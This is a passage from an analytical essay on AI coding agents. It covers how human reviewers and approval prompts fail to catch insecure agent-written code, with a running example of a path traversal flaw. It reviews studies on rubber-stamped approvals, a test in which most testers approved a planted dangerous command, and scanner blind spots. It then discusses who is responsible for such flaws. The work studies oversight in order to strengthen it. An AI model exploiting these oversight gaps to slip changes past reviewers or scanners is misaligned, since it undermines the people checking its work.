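In *AI builds, We Analyze*, Ghammam and Almukhtar (2026) looked only at changes to build code, the instructions that assemble a program from its parts, including outside libraries. Reviewers may find such changes dull. Developers merged 61.4% of 387 agent pull requests that touched build code, mostly right after the automated checks passed and without changes. One reviewer wrote, "You are awesome! You can take my job now", and many wrote only "LGTM" (looks good to me).

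Ghammam and Almukhtar also ran an automated scanner on the build files before and after each change. In 66 of the 945 files, the agents had introduced 364 "code smells", signs of poor design that may cause trouble later. The most common was a request for whatever version of a library is newest, which can make the program change without warning. Five were passwords or similar credentials written into the file. The scan covered rejected pull requests as well as merged ones, and Ghammam and Almukhtar don't report how many of the smells reached a main branch, so it's unclear how many of them reviewers approved. In most files the scanner found nothing wrong either before or after the change, so a quick "LGTM" was often an adequate answer to a trivial edit.

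### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers say they are more suspicious of AI code than the repository data suggest. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests, using matching questions about AI-written and human-written ones. About 65% said they initially trusted the AI-written ones less, and 61% said they wanted more evidence before approving them.

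Rahman and colleagues also asked what people would do if part of a change was probably fine but they couldn't verify it in time. In that case, 19.4% said they would block human code until someone resolved the doubt, and 43.9% said they would block AI code. The researchers also asked what usually satisfies people that they have checked enough. For AI code, 55.2% said they had to reason through the critical cases themselves, compared with 28.5% for human code. Someone who really did that with Ana's feature might well ask what happens when the file name contains two dots.

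These answers are about typical behaviour, and people may describe the reviewer they would like to be. In Yu and colleagues' data, reviewers asked for changes in 11.2% of their first reviews of agent code and 5.6% of their latest. The two studies cover different people and periods, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but these rates are lower than one would expect if nearly half of reviewers held back AI code whenever they were unsure.

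In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep pace with the code agents produce, but 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of that code. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so some respondents must have said both. Perhaps they read everything and fall behind, or perhaps they consider a review careful even if they don't read every line.

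Volume was only part of the difficulty. About half of Wu and colleagues' respondents found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. Agarwal and colleagues found similar complaints in blog posts and Reddit threads about code review. Developers wrote that polished code makes reviewers less careful, and that nobody can explain why an agent chose one approach over another. If Ben had asked Ana why the download code accepted any file name, she might not have known. These accounts explain how a conscientious reviewer could miss a problem, but they don't show how often this happens.

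### Experiments on suspicion and scrutiny

If reviewers distrust AI code, labelling it might make them read more carefully. Khojah and colleagues tested this by tracking the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they each reviewed four short Python files. Some of the files had a label attributing part of the code to an AI tool. Humans had written all of the code, so any difference in reading came from the label.

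Participants spent longer looking at code with the label, up to 60% longer when it was complex. But the distance their eyes jumped between pauses, which tends to be shorter when someone reads in detail, hardly changed. Khojah and colleagues conclude that the reviewers spent more time on labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly. Viewing time is therefore a doubtful measure of scrutiny, even when an eye tracker confirms that the person was looking. The researchers planted faults in every file but didn't record how many the participants found, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time helped.

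Suspicion can also lead people to reject code for the wrong reason. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) describes an experiment in which 111 master's students and 14 professionals chose between fixes for security flaws. Participants tended to abandon a fix they had chosen once they learned that an AI model had written it, and to take the human one regardless of technical merit. A reviewer like this would stop some bad AI changes, but only by chance, and might approve the same bad code if it had Ana's name on it.

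Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues that comes closer to the counterfactual test. In it, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision, and some of the revisions were wrong. Telling participants that an AI or a human had written the revision made no detectable difference, but they accepted more of the wrong revisions when the code was more complicated. If these results hold for whole pull requests, a team would gain more from smaller and simpler changes than from labels warning that an AI wrote the code.

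Giving reviewers an AI assistant doesn't clearly solve the problem either. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of AI-written reviews. They found more minor issues but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. The assistant drew their attention to what it had flagged. AI reviewers have probably improved since, but a long list of small remarks could still make a review look thorough when the reviewer has missed a serious flaw.

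### Approving what an agent does

Ben approved finished code, but Ana probably had to approve a series of much smaller steps while the agent was still working. Coding agents often ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. If the user carelessly allows a command, it can delete data or send a password elsewhere without leaving anything in the diff for a code reviewer to see.

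Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click without reading. It could equally mean that about 97% of the requests are harmless, and users may reject plans more out of preference than vigilance. The approval rate alone can't show which explanation is right, just as it can't show whether Yu and colleagues' reviewers had grown careless.

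For a more direct test, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. At some point in each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, but only about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

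This directly tests whether reviewers stop bad requests, since each tester faced one and either stopped it or didn't. It is also much stronger evidence of habituation than a rising approval rate, because the request was dangerous no matter how reliable the agent's ordinary requests were. Most of the testers presumably knew enough to refuse a clearly dangerous command, but they weren't paying enough attention.

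The exact figure deserves some caution. Anthropic published it to promote an automated check that replaces most of the requests, and reports that this check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them careless. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and that usually makes people more careful.

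Developers also report approving agent actions without close review. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% said they often did this for at least one type of action. The figure was 61% among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. A developer can read code changes carefully and still approve permission requests without much scrutiny. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help. Of the respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavier users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests, but the gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

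The 13.6% isn't an estimate of how often a code reviewer catches a flaw. A permission request interrupts other work and needs an answer in seconds, while reviewing a pull request is a task in itself. The missing check in Ana's feature is also harder to spot than a plainly destructive command. None of these experiments measured how often a reviewer in Ben's position stops an agent's pull request that contains a planted security flaw.

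A company could test its own reviewers by occasionally submitting a change with a known flaw, making sure the change can't reach customers, and counting how many reviewers send it back. The result would apply only to the kinds of flaws planted, so a team worried about customers' files should plant flaws like Ana's. The company would need to tell reviewers that such tests happen, both to be fair and because expecting a planted flaw might keep them alert.

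After an incident it is too late for that, so an investigator has to judge Ben's review on less evidence. They can ask him which parts of the diff he opened and what he was looking for. They can also check whether he has ever sent back a change for a flaw like this one, and how many other pull requests he approved that afternoon.

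## How often insecure AI code gets through

Most pull requests probably have no security flaw, even when an agent wrote them, and Ben could defend his four-minute approval on that basis. But published estimates of how often AI code is insecure range from under 2% to nearly half, so it is hard to say how big a risk he took. Much of the spread comes from researchers counting different things.

### Four rates that are easy to confuse

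Some researchers give an AI model a set of programming tasks and count how many of its answers contain a security weakness. Nobody reviews or edits the code before it is checked, so the count reflects only the model's work.

In other studies, people write code with an AI tool, and researchers count how many of the finished programs are insecure. The participants could have rejected or repaired every suggestion, so this rate shows how often developers accept insecure code.

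Researchers studying real projects usually measure flaws merged per commit or per line. They can't inspect hundreds of thousands of changes by hand, so they run a scanner on the code before and after each change and count the new security findings. These findings are possible weaknesses that an attacker may or may not be able to exploit. Some researchers also count commits on side branches, even those that were never merged.

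Researchers can also track flaws after they enter a project and report the share still present later. A high share doesn't mean there are many flaws. A project that fixes neither of its two flaws has a share of 100%, while one that fixes 900 of its 1,000 flaws has a share of 10% but still has 100 flaws.

Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) found that AI models wrote insecure code on about 44% of test tasks. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues collected, 59.4% of the lines that agents produced reached a commit. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) found that 22.7% of the issues introduced by AI commits were still in the latest version of the code. These rates count different things (tasks, lines and issues), so their product, about 6%, is not the share of AI tasks that leave a lasting security flaw.

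That 6% is meaningless because the three percentages behind it measure different things. The 44% is a share of tasks chosen to test security, and many everyday programming tasks offer far fewer chances to go wrong. The 59.4% is a share of lines, and the 22.7% is a share of issues that mostly have nothing to do with security. Even if the units matched, multiplying the percentages would work only if flaws were removed at the same rate as everything else, and they probably aren't. Developers delete code they can see is bad, but Ana's download feature worked when she tried it. A flaw that a developer and a reviewer have both missed is also likely to be hard to see, so it should last longer than average. To measure how many flaws survive each stage, someone would have to follow the same changes from first draft to latest version, using one definition of a flaw throughout.

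### What models write when nobody checks

The best-known early figure comes from *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, in which Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot soon after its launch in 2021. They gave it 89 programming scenarios in which it could make a well-known security mistake. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable. That figure applies to a completion tool built on an early model, working on problems the researchers picked because they were risky, but people still quote it, often as if it described everyday AI code.

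Models have become far better at programming since then, but Veracode's tests suggest that they haven't become much better at avoiding such mistakes unprompted. For the 2026 report, Veracode gave 80 tasks to 11 new models. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, produced secure code on 68% of them, and six scored between 50% and 53%. The average across the more than 100 models Veracode has tested is 56%. Large models did about as well as small ones, and models specialised in coding (51%) did about as well as general ones (52%).

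The 44% figure is an average across models that doesn't account for how much each one is used, so if most developers choose the best models, they see insecure drafts less often than that. The result also depends heavily on which weaknesses are tested. The test covers four types of weakness in four programming languages. Models wrote secure code on only 15% of the tasks about cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run a script in another user's browser, according to Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026), an infographic on the same results. If the four types carry equal weight, the rate of secure code for the other three must average close to 70%.

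The test may not include path traversal, Ana's kind of flaw. The four types in the 2025 edition were cross-site scripting, SQL injection (slipping commands into a database query), log injection and weak cryptography. If Veracode kept them, the 56% doesn't cover path traversal. In the 2025 tasks, a model also had to fill in one missing function in one attempt. A coding agent can read the rest of the project, run a scanner and revise its work, so its finished drafts could be better than the ones tested.

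Veracode sells software that finds security flaws, so it has a commercial interest in reporting alarming numbers, but its basic result is believable and useful. A developer who asks for a feature without mentioning security can't count on the model to add the necessary protections.

### What developers accept

Two experiments from 2023 tested whether people catch these mistakes. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, describes their conclusions as partly conflicting.

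In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry and colleagues gave 47 people a few short programming tasks that each involved a security problem. Some had an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model, not the current coding agent of the same name. On most tasks, people with the assistant wrote less secure code than those without it. They were also more likely to believe their code was secure. One task was to open files only inside a permitted folder, which requires almost exactly the check missing from Ana's feature.

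In *Lost at C*, Sandoval and colleagues asked 58 students to program a shopping list in C, a language where small errors in handling memory can create serious weaknesses. Some of the students had an assistant based on Codex. Their rate of severe security bugs was at most about 10% higher than that of the students working alone, so the assistant seemed to make little difference to security.

The studies disagree partly because the tasks differed. In Perry and colleagues' experiment, success usually depended on one security decision, such as which encryption method to use, so accepting one bad suggestion could make the whole solution insecure. Sandoval and colleagues' students wrote a shopping list in C, an ordinary exercise with many small opportunities for error, and students make plenty of memory errors in C even without an assistant. Perry and colleagues' participants also typed requests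 into a separate window and got back whole blocks of code, while Sandoval and colleagues' students received completions as they typed. The teams measured security differently too, one judging whole solutions and the other counting bugs relative to the amount of code. With so few participants, chance could also account for some of the gap.

Perry and colleagues' setup is closer to Ana's situation. She received a finished block, and the danger was in one decision she hadn't thought about. But neither experiment gives a usable rate for 2026, because the models were primitive by current standards and participants worked directly on the code instead of handing whole tasks to an agent. The misplaced confidence is the finding most likely to carry over, because it concerns people more than models, though a new experiment would have to confirm it.

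### Security findings in committed code

Baumann and colleagues studied code that developers had committed, running the scanner Semgrep on the changed files before and after each commit. The table shows the number of new findings per 1,000 lines in the April and September 2026 releases of their dataset. The last column applies the September rates to 20,000 lines.

| Who wrote the commit | April release | September release | Findings in 20,000 lines |
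|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 0.08 | 0.12 | 2.4 |
| Human and agent | 0.14 | 0.15 | 3.0 |
| At least 99% agent | 0.76 | 0.47 | 9.4 |
| All commits | 0.11 | 0.13 | 2.6 |

If one team writes 20,000 lines by hand and another has an agent write 20,000, the scanner should flag two or three new problems in the handwritten code and nine or ten in the agent's. At the mixed-commit rate of 0.15 findings per 1,000 lines, Ana's 400 lines would contain 0.06 findings on average, or about one finding per 17 changes of that size. On these numbers, Ben was right to expect the scanner to find nothing.

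The gap between agent-written and human-only commits is not fixed. It shrank from more than ninefold to about fourfold between April and September. The agents may have improved, but the two releases also cover different projects.

The overall rate of 0.13 is surprisingly low, given that agents wrote practically all the committed code in 41.1% of sessions. If those sessions had also contributed 41.1% of the lines, the overall rate would be about 0.27. With a rate of 0.13, fully agent-written commits can account for only about 3% of the lines, or 6% under the most unfavourable rounding. Taken at face value, the published rates also imply that human-only commits make up at least two thirds of the lines, though they come from only a quarter of the sessions.

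So some human-only commits must be very large. People sometimes commit a copy of an outside library or thousands of lines that a program generated. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, examined lines from merged pull requests in 215 other repositories and found that 34.1% of the human lines were in folders for such material. The share was 3.8% for Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code together, and 0.3% for Devin. If 34.1% of the lines in the human-only commits here were also copied or generated, and the scanner found nothing in them, the rate for code that people wrote would be 0.18 instead of 0.12. The agents' rate would then be about 2.6 times the human rate instead of four times. This is only an illustration, because Baumann and colleagues don't report how many lines came from bulk commits.

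The agents may also have had riskier work. In the April release, fully agent-written commits removed 0.52 existing findings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.04 for human-only commits, which suggests that agents worked more often on code where security matters. Agents still had a higher net rate (findings added minus findings removed), at 0.24 per 1,000 lines compared with 0.04 for people, but the difference is probably due in part to the tasks.

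A third of the findings concerned automation scripts that refer to an outside component by a movable label, so whoever controls the component can change it without the project noticing. That is a risk, but nobody could use it to download a customer's documents directly. Another 13% were in JavaScript code that builds a file path from unchecked input, which is very similar to Ana's flaw. Baumann and colleagues don't break these types down by who wrote the commit, so one common rule could account for much of the gap.

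I would still expect agent-written code in these projects to contain more findings per line than handwritten code.

The size of the difference is much less certain than its direction. A manager who budgets for "four times the flaws" is relying on an estimate, and the true multiple could easily be two or eight.

### How many flaws remain

Liu and colleagues studied far more code but did not compare it with human-written code. They collected 302,579 commits with an explicit trace of an AI tool from 6,299 public repositories, and scanned the Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files before and after each commit. The scanners reported at least one new security issue in 5,142 commits (1.7%). Overall, the AI commits added about 1.5 security issues for every one they fixed.

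The 1.7% figure is probably too low for commits that changed relevant code. In an earlier version of the paper, 8.7% of all AI commits introduced any kind of issue, but the rate for each of the five tools was at least 17.3%. Both can be true only if the rates for individual tools leave out many commits, presumably those with no code that the scanners could read. If the security figure includes those commits, the rate among the rest is at least twice as high.

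But many of the issues are minor. The earlier version lists 24,607 security issues, of which 4,040 are error handlers that do nothing and 1,718 are lines that only load Python's module for running other programs. Together these make up almost a quarter of the total, and few of them would let an attacker in.

Liu and colleagues checked the latest version of each project and found 22.7% of all issues still there. Most issues were "code smells" such as unused variables, so this figure mainly reflects how long untidy code remains. An earlier version of the paper reported that 41.1% of security issues remained, compared with 24.2% of all issues. The current version has no separate figure for security, but the overall share is slightly lower and the ratio of security issues added to fixed has dropped from nearly two to about 1.5, so the 41.1% may be out of date as well.

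A flaw can also disappear without anyone fixing it. Liu and colleagues count an issue as resolved when someone deletes or completely rewrites its file. They also collected commits from every branch, so a flaw on an unmerged branch could look fixed. Both choices would make the share of flaws that remain look too low.

An issue's age affected whether it remained in the code less than one might expect. In the earlier version, 24.8% of issues introduced in the previous three months were still present, compared with 19.2% of those more than nine months old. This suggests that people tend to leave an issue alone if they don't remove it early. The comparison is rough because the older issues came from different tools and projects.

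A short-lived flaw can still do damage. Copilot added a feature to Microsoft's open-source program Data Formulator that inserted a table name supplied by the user directly into a database query, so an attacker who controlled the name could have added their own commands. A maintainer replaced the code several weeks later, and the flaw now counts as resolved. By contrast, a web request with no time limit, which Devin wrote in December 2024, still counts as a surviving security issue, although the worst likely result is that the program hangs.

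Liu and colleagues left out a comparison with human-written code because unlabelled AI code would have made it unreliable. That is a fair reason, but without the comparison, their results can't show whether teams neglect flaws in AI code more than flaws in their own. Security flaws in handwritten code can also last for years.

### Evidence that agents do no worse than people

Kraishan did compare agents with people, and found risky code patterns less often in the agents' work. Using the AIDev dataset, Kraishan searched 7,708 agent pull requests and 1,225 human ones for patterns linked to eight types of weakness, excluding any that added more than 5,000 lines. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agent pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones, mostly because the agents wrote fewer passwords into the code and made less use of commands that execute text as a program.

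This seems to contradict Baumann and colleagues, but the two studies cover different agents. Codex wrote most of the agent pull requests in Kraishan's sample, and only 2.5% of its pull requests contained a pattern. For Claude Code, which produced most of the sessions in Baumann and colleagues' data, the figure was 9.5%, about twice the human rate. Claude Code's pull requests had a median of 495 changed lines, compared with 52 for people, and per line the difference from human code was negligible. A reviewer deciding how carefully to read a pull request needs the risk per pull request, while a company choosing how to get a given amount of code written needs the risk per line, and the two measures can lead to different conclusions.

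Kraishan's sample of pull requests ends in July 2025, before most of the growth in fully agent-written sessions that Baumann and colleagues observed, and it includes some that nobody merged. The result is good evidence against a general rule that agents write less secure code than people, but weaker evidence of what developers commit today.

Teams don't generally revert agents' work more often than people's. Khosravani and Mockus found that people later reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. For Aider, the rates were 0.17% and 0.90%. OpenHands, an open-source agent, had a higher rate than people, at 1.38% against 1.03%. In Kraishan's data, Codex's rate was much lower than people's (6.1% against 11.5%), Devin's was higher (14.5%), and the other three agents' rates were statistically indistinguishable from people's.

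Kraishan's rates are so much higher partly because of the method. Kraishan counted a pull request as reverted if any commit in the next 90 days touched its most-changed file and had a message indicating a revert. That commit might have undone someone else's work on the same file. The comparison between groups can still be useful, but 11.5% is not a credible estimate of how often human pull requests are reverted.

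Rahman, Begoug and Shihab studied whether people soon rewrite agents' code. They followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests until the end of 2025 and compared agent and human lines within the same repositories. People did not change agent lines sooner in any of the main comparisons. When every pull request counted equally, people changed agent lines at a rate about 17% lower than human lines at any given time, but the difference was not statistically significant when every line counted equally.

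The measured share of code that people later change depends on how the changes are weighted. Suppose people submit 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody touches. People have then changed 91% of the code if every line counts equally, but only 1% if every pull request does. The same problem affects any rate of security findings per line when a few huge commits supply most of the lines.

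Reverts and rewrites are weak evidence about security. Teams revert a change when they notice a problem, and nobody noticed Ana's. Her code could have stayed untouched for years because the download button worked. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab recognise this possibility and checked whether later changes to agent code were more often bug fixes than changes to human code. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that modified agent code, slightly more than the 32.5% for human code. The small difference is mildly reassuring about ordinary bugs, which users tend to report, but less so about flaws that only an attacker would look for.

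### Ordinary changes and risky ones

Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026) provide more direct evidence in *The Quiet Contributions*, which scanned Python projects before and after 4,762 agent pull requests that people had merged or closed without comment. In 98.53% of cases, the number of security findings didn't change. Accepted and rejected pull requests had similar effects on security, so there is no sign that the people deciding were filtering out insecure ones, though there were few to filter out.

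This result is too narrow to justify quick approvals. Codex wrote 4,557 of the pull requests. Hasan and colleagues compared totals, so a change that fixed one weakness and created another counted as making no difference. They also had no human-written pull requests for comparison.

The results differ for changes that concern security. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) selected 675 security-related pull requests made by AI agents, using keywords and then an AI model to remove irrelevant ones. Of these, 104 (15.4%) introduced at least one new finding, and the median among those 104 was three. About a tenth of all the findings were path traversal. Developers merged many of the flawed pull requests but rejected the one with the most findings (109).

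The two measures aren't identical, but a tenfold difference is too large to blame on that alone. It makes sense that code handling passwords, permissions or outside input would have more security findings than a change to a chart's colours. This weakens Ben's defence. Most agent pull requests are harmless, but most of them don't take a file name from a stranger and open the file. Ana's feature did, so the average for all pull requests was the wrong guide to how carefully he should read it. (A search for security keywords might have missed her pull request, since its description would probably have mentioned only downloads.)

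### What scanners miss

Almost all the figures for real projects depend on scanners, and small changes to a scanner's rules can change the results greatly. An early version of Kraishan's rule for path traversal also matched ordinary lines that load code from a neighbouring folder, which inflated the count for this weakness roughly 150-fold. Kraishan then tightened the rule to match only code that joins a path inside the command that opens a file.

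The tighter rule could easily miss Ana's flaw. If the agent's code built the address on one line and opened the file a few lines later, the pattern wouldn't match. A broader rule would catch the flaw, but might also flag code that has the proper check between those two steps. Developers who see many false alarms may start to ignore the true ones.

Scanners are even worse at finding mistakes in a program's logic. Suppose Ana's feature had stayed inside the downloads folder but let any logged-in customer open any other customer's invoice. No line would look dangerous. A reviewer or a tool would need to know which customer owns each file, and that other customers shouldn't see it, to recognise the flaw. The scanner studies would therefore hardly show whether agents make this kind of mistake more or less often than people.

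A separate problem is the lack of a human comparison. Pearce and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, Hasan and colleagues, and Rabbi and colleagues all measured AI code alone, and Veracode's headline results compare models only with one another. These findings can show that AI code needs checking, but not that it needs more checking than a human colleague's code.

### More code at the same rate

Even if agents wrote code as secure as people's, the total number of flaws could rise sharply because there is more code. According to Anthropic's filing, the average engineer's daily code contribution was more than 45 times its 2024 level. At 45 times, an engineer who added 100 lines a day in 2024 would now add 4,500. At the human-only rate of 0.12 findings per 1,000 lines, the scanner would have flagged a problem in that engineer's work about once every 83 working days in 2024, and would flag one about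 every second day now. At the rate for fully agent-written commits, it would now flag about two new problems a day.

Few companies have seen their output grow that much, and scanners can detect many of these problems before anyone merges the code. But a team that got one finding every four months had time to discuss each one properly. With two a day, someone has to choose which ones a person should review, and that someone may be neither Ana nor Ben.

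## What it means to be responsible for code

"Responsible" has several meanings. A party can be responsible for a flaw because it caused the flaw, had the job of preventing it, deserves blame for it, has to explain it, or owes compensation for it. So if customers ask who was responsible for the stolen files, "Ana", "Ben", "the platform team" and "the company" could all be true answers. People often prove one kind of responsibility and assume they have proved the others.

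### Five meanings of one word

Many parties can cause the same harm. The files would have been safe if the agent had included the check, if Ana had asked for it, if Ben had sent the change back, or if the platform team had required a security specialist's approval. The outsider also caused the theft and deserves more blame than anyone at the company. But the company was supposed to keep outsiders out, so the outsider's guilt doesn't excuse the company.

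The job of preventing a flaw comes with a role. Ben took on some of that job when he agreed to review the change, and the platform team has it when deciding how much review risky code needs. Someone can fail at the job without deserving blame. If Ben had just joined the company and had asked for security training without getting it, it would be harsh to blame him for missing a path traversal flaw.

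Giving an account means explaining events to someone who is entitled to ask about them. The head of engineering may have to give customers an account even if she had never heard of the download feature. Compensation makes up for the loss, usually in money, and a company can owe it even if all its employees behaved reasonably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability and so overlook other questions, such as who ought to answer for the harm.

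In one version of the story, each kind of responsibility falls mainly on a different party. The agent left out the check. The platform team had the job of scanning for such flaws, but its scanner had broken down without warning. Ben knew the danger and had plenty of time to look, but didn't, so he deserves the blame. The head of engineering has to explain the theft, and the company has to pay.

### Knowledge and control

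Philosophers usually hold that a person can be blamed for an action only if they know the relevant facts about what they are doing and can choose freely among alternatives (Matthias 2004, *The responsibility gap*).

Suppose Ana would need an hour to read the agent's code properly, but her manager wants the feature live in 20 minutes, so she submits it unread. Ignorance is a good excuse only if the person couldn't reasonably have avoided it. Ana doesn't know about the missing check, but she does know that she hasn't read the code. A strict reading of the knowledge condition would make her blameless, but it would also let anyone escape blame by not reading the code.

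She also has more control than the deadline seems to allow. She can't read everything in 20 minutes, but she can ask for more time, or write in the pull request that she hasn't read the part that opens the file. Writing that note would take a minute, and Ben would know where to look. If she leaves it out, she deserves some blame for letting him assume she had checked, but little for missing a flaw she had no time to find. If she warns her manager and he orders the release anyway, most of the blame moves to him, because he knew the risk and set the deadline. Pressure reduces control by degrees, so a developer who risks dismissal by objecting has less control than one who risks an awkward conversation.

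Some developers choose not to read the code. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) defines vibe coding as a method in which developers check code by watching what the program does instead of inspecting it line by line. Baumann and colleagues' definition, by contrast, was based on the agent's share of the lines. Watching the program may be enough for a change to a chart's colours, but it can't reveal a flaw like Ana's. A developer who relies on it for code that handles requests from strangers has little excuse for not knowing about such a flaw.

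### Many hands

Even when somebody is to blame, it can be hard to find out who. The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about this "problem of many hands" among public officials in 1980, and in 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restates her argument. A person is to blame for a harm if their faulty action caused it. In a large computer system, the events just before a failure may be far removed from the decisions that led to it, so it is hard to connect the harm with anyone's fault.

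Nissenbaum found this difficulty at four levels. A company may have nobody responsible for all the decisions about a program. Separate groups write its parts and take others from outside. The finished program depends on other programs, and all of them run on hardware that can also fail. Cooper and colleagues add that AI systems often include models that were themselves built by many people. Ana's feature therefore has contributors from outside the company as well as within it.

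Nissenbaum also warned against making the computer a scapegoat. When people find that a computer caused an error, they tend to underestimate the part humans played. She compared blaming a computer to blaming a bullet for a shooting, since the bullet does the damage but has no intentions. A coding agent is much more complicated than a bullet, but saying that the AI wrote the code still doesn't explain why the company released it.

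The main objection to the many-hands argument is that a culprit may exist even when they are hard to find. Cooper and colleagues accept this, and call tracing such harms a technical challenge that people can address. In the Snowflake dispute, a reporter corrected the mistaken story within hours by opening the separate commits. At Ana's company, an investigator could identify everyone involved within a morning and still not know whom to blame, because it is hard to decide what each of them should have done.

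### Who has to answer to whom

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is a person or body, such as a manager, a court or a journalist, to whom the actor must explain and justify their conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Publishing information isn't enough under this definition of accountability. A complete log of Ana's session with the agent would make her work transparent, but nobody would be accountable for it until someone could question her. The agent can't take her place because, although it can produce an explanation of its code, it has no job or money to lose.

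Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with many hands:

- It can hold the whole organisation to account, without working out who did what.
- It can go to the person at the top, who then questions the people below.
- It can pick any member and hold them accountable for everything, which Bovens finds hard to square with modern ideas of fairness.
- It can judge each individual by their own contribution, which Bovens considers the fairest approach when punishment is at stake.

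A company can combine these approaches. The customers may demand an explanation from the company, which then has to find out what Ana, Ben and the platform team each did, including who chose the one-approval rule and why. Somebody may have copied the rule from an older project and since left. Bovens describes this kind of organisational behaviour as a mixture of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

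Some scholars think reporting, justifying and debating are enough for accountability, but Bovens answers that without possible consequences the actor is only providing information. A more serious limit is that the definition doesn't show whether the forum has called the right person. As Cooper and colleagues point out, people can be accountable because of their money or rank, even if they did nothing wrong. Ben could be questioned, judged and penalised at a formal hearing even if he is the wrong person to punish.

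### The responsibility gap

Matthias raises the more radical possibility that nobody is responsible. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer's manual describes what it will do, and the operator accepts responsibility for that by switching it on. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode.

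This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning while in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and the company loses a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Matthias concludes that in such cases nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible, and calls this a responsibility gap.

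A coding agent fits the argument only in part. Neither Ana nor the tool provider can predict exactly what it will write, but they don't need to, because people can read the code before it runs. The lift's decisions, by contrast, take effect at once. In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias argues that human checking would defeat the purpose, because hospitals would use the software where no expert was available. But Ana's company employs people who can read code, so checking is possible, although reading all of it would use up some of the time that the agent saves.

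Others reply that no gap exists as long as someone chose to use the tool. When the platform team gave an agent access to the company's code, the team knew that agents make unpredictable mistakes, so it took that risk on the company's behalf. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues more cautiously that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a gap, and that a gap isn't necessarily a problem.

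The reply works well for accounts and compensation. Whoever chose the agent can explain the choice, and the company that profits from it can pay for the damage. The reply works less well for blame, because a careful choice can still turn out badly. A patient who picks a good surgeon isn't to blame for the surgeon's mistake. Matthias also distinguishes responsibility for selling a risky lift from responsibility for what the lift did on a particular day, and the same distinction applies to choosing an agent. If Ana's employer told her to use the agent, she may not have chosen it at all.

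There may sometimes be a responsibility gap, but it is narrower than Matthias suggests. Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, which makes it seem that if nobody deserves blame, nobody has to answer for the harm or pay for it. But Matthias also describes an ordinary accident in which a technician on Earth loses a vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost. Similarly, a company can compensate customers for a flaw that nobody could reasonably have caught.

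### Moral crumple zones

When it is hard to say who deserves the blame, the person nearest to the failure may get it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but in an automated system, a person with little control absorbs the blame and so protects the technology.

One of Elish's examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. At one point the angle was so steep that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot started to correct the angle, the reading became valid and the warning sounded again. All 228 people on board died. American news outlets focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew these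 sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them.

Elish acknowledges that not every automated system has a moral crumple zone. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians had almost no way of knowing that anything was wrong, and by the time the public heard about the accidents, months of inquiries had already pointed to the software.

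Ben could easily become a crumple zone. The company might announce that an engineer had approved the change, which would be true but would draw attention away from the one-approval rule. Farrag and Saber found a similar arrangement at Cursor, whose terms make the user responsible for evaluating the tool's suggestions even when the agent approves changes itself.

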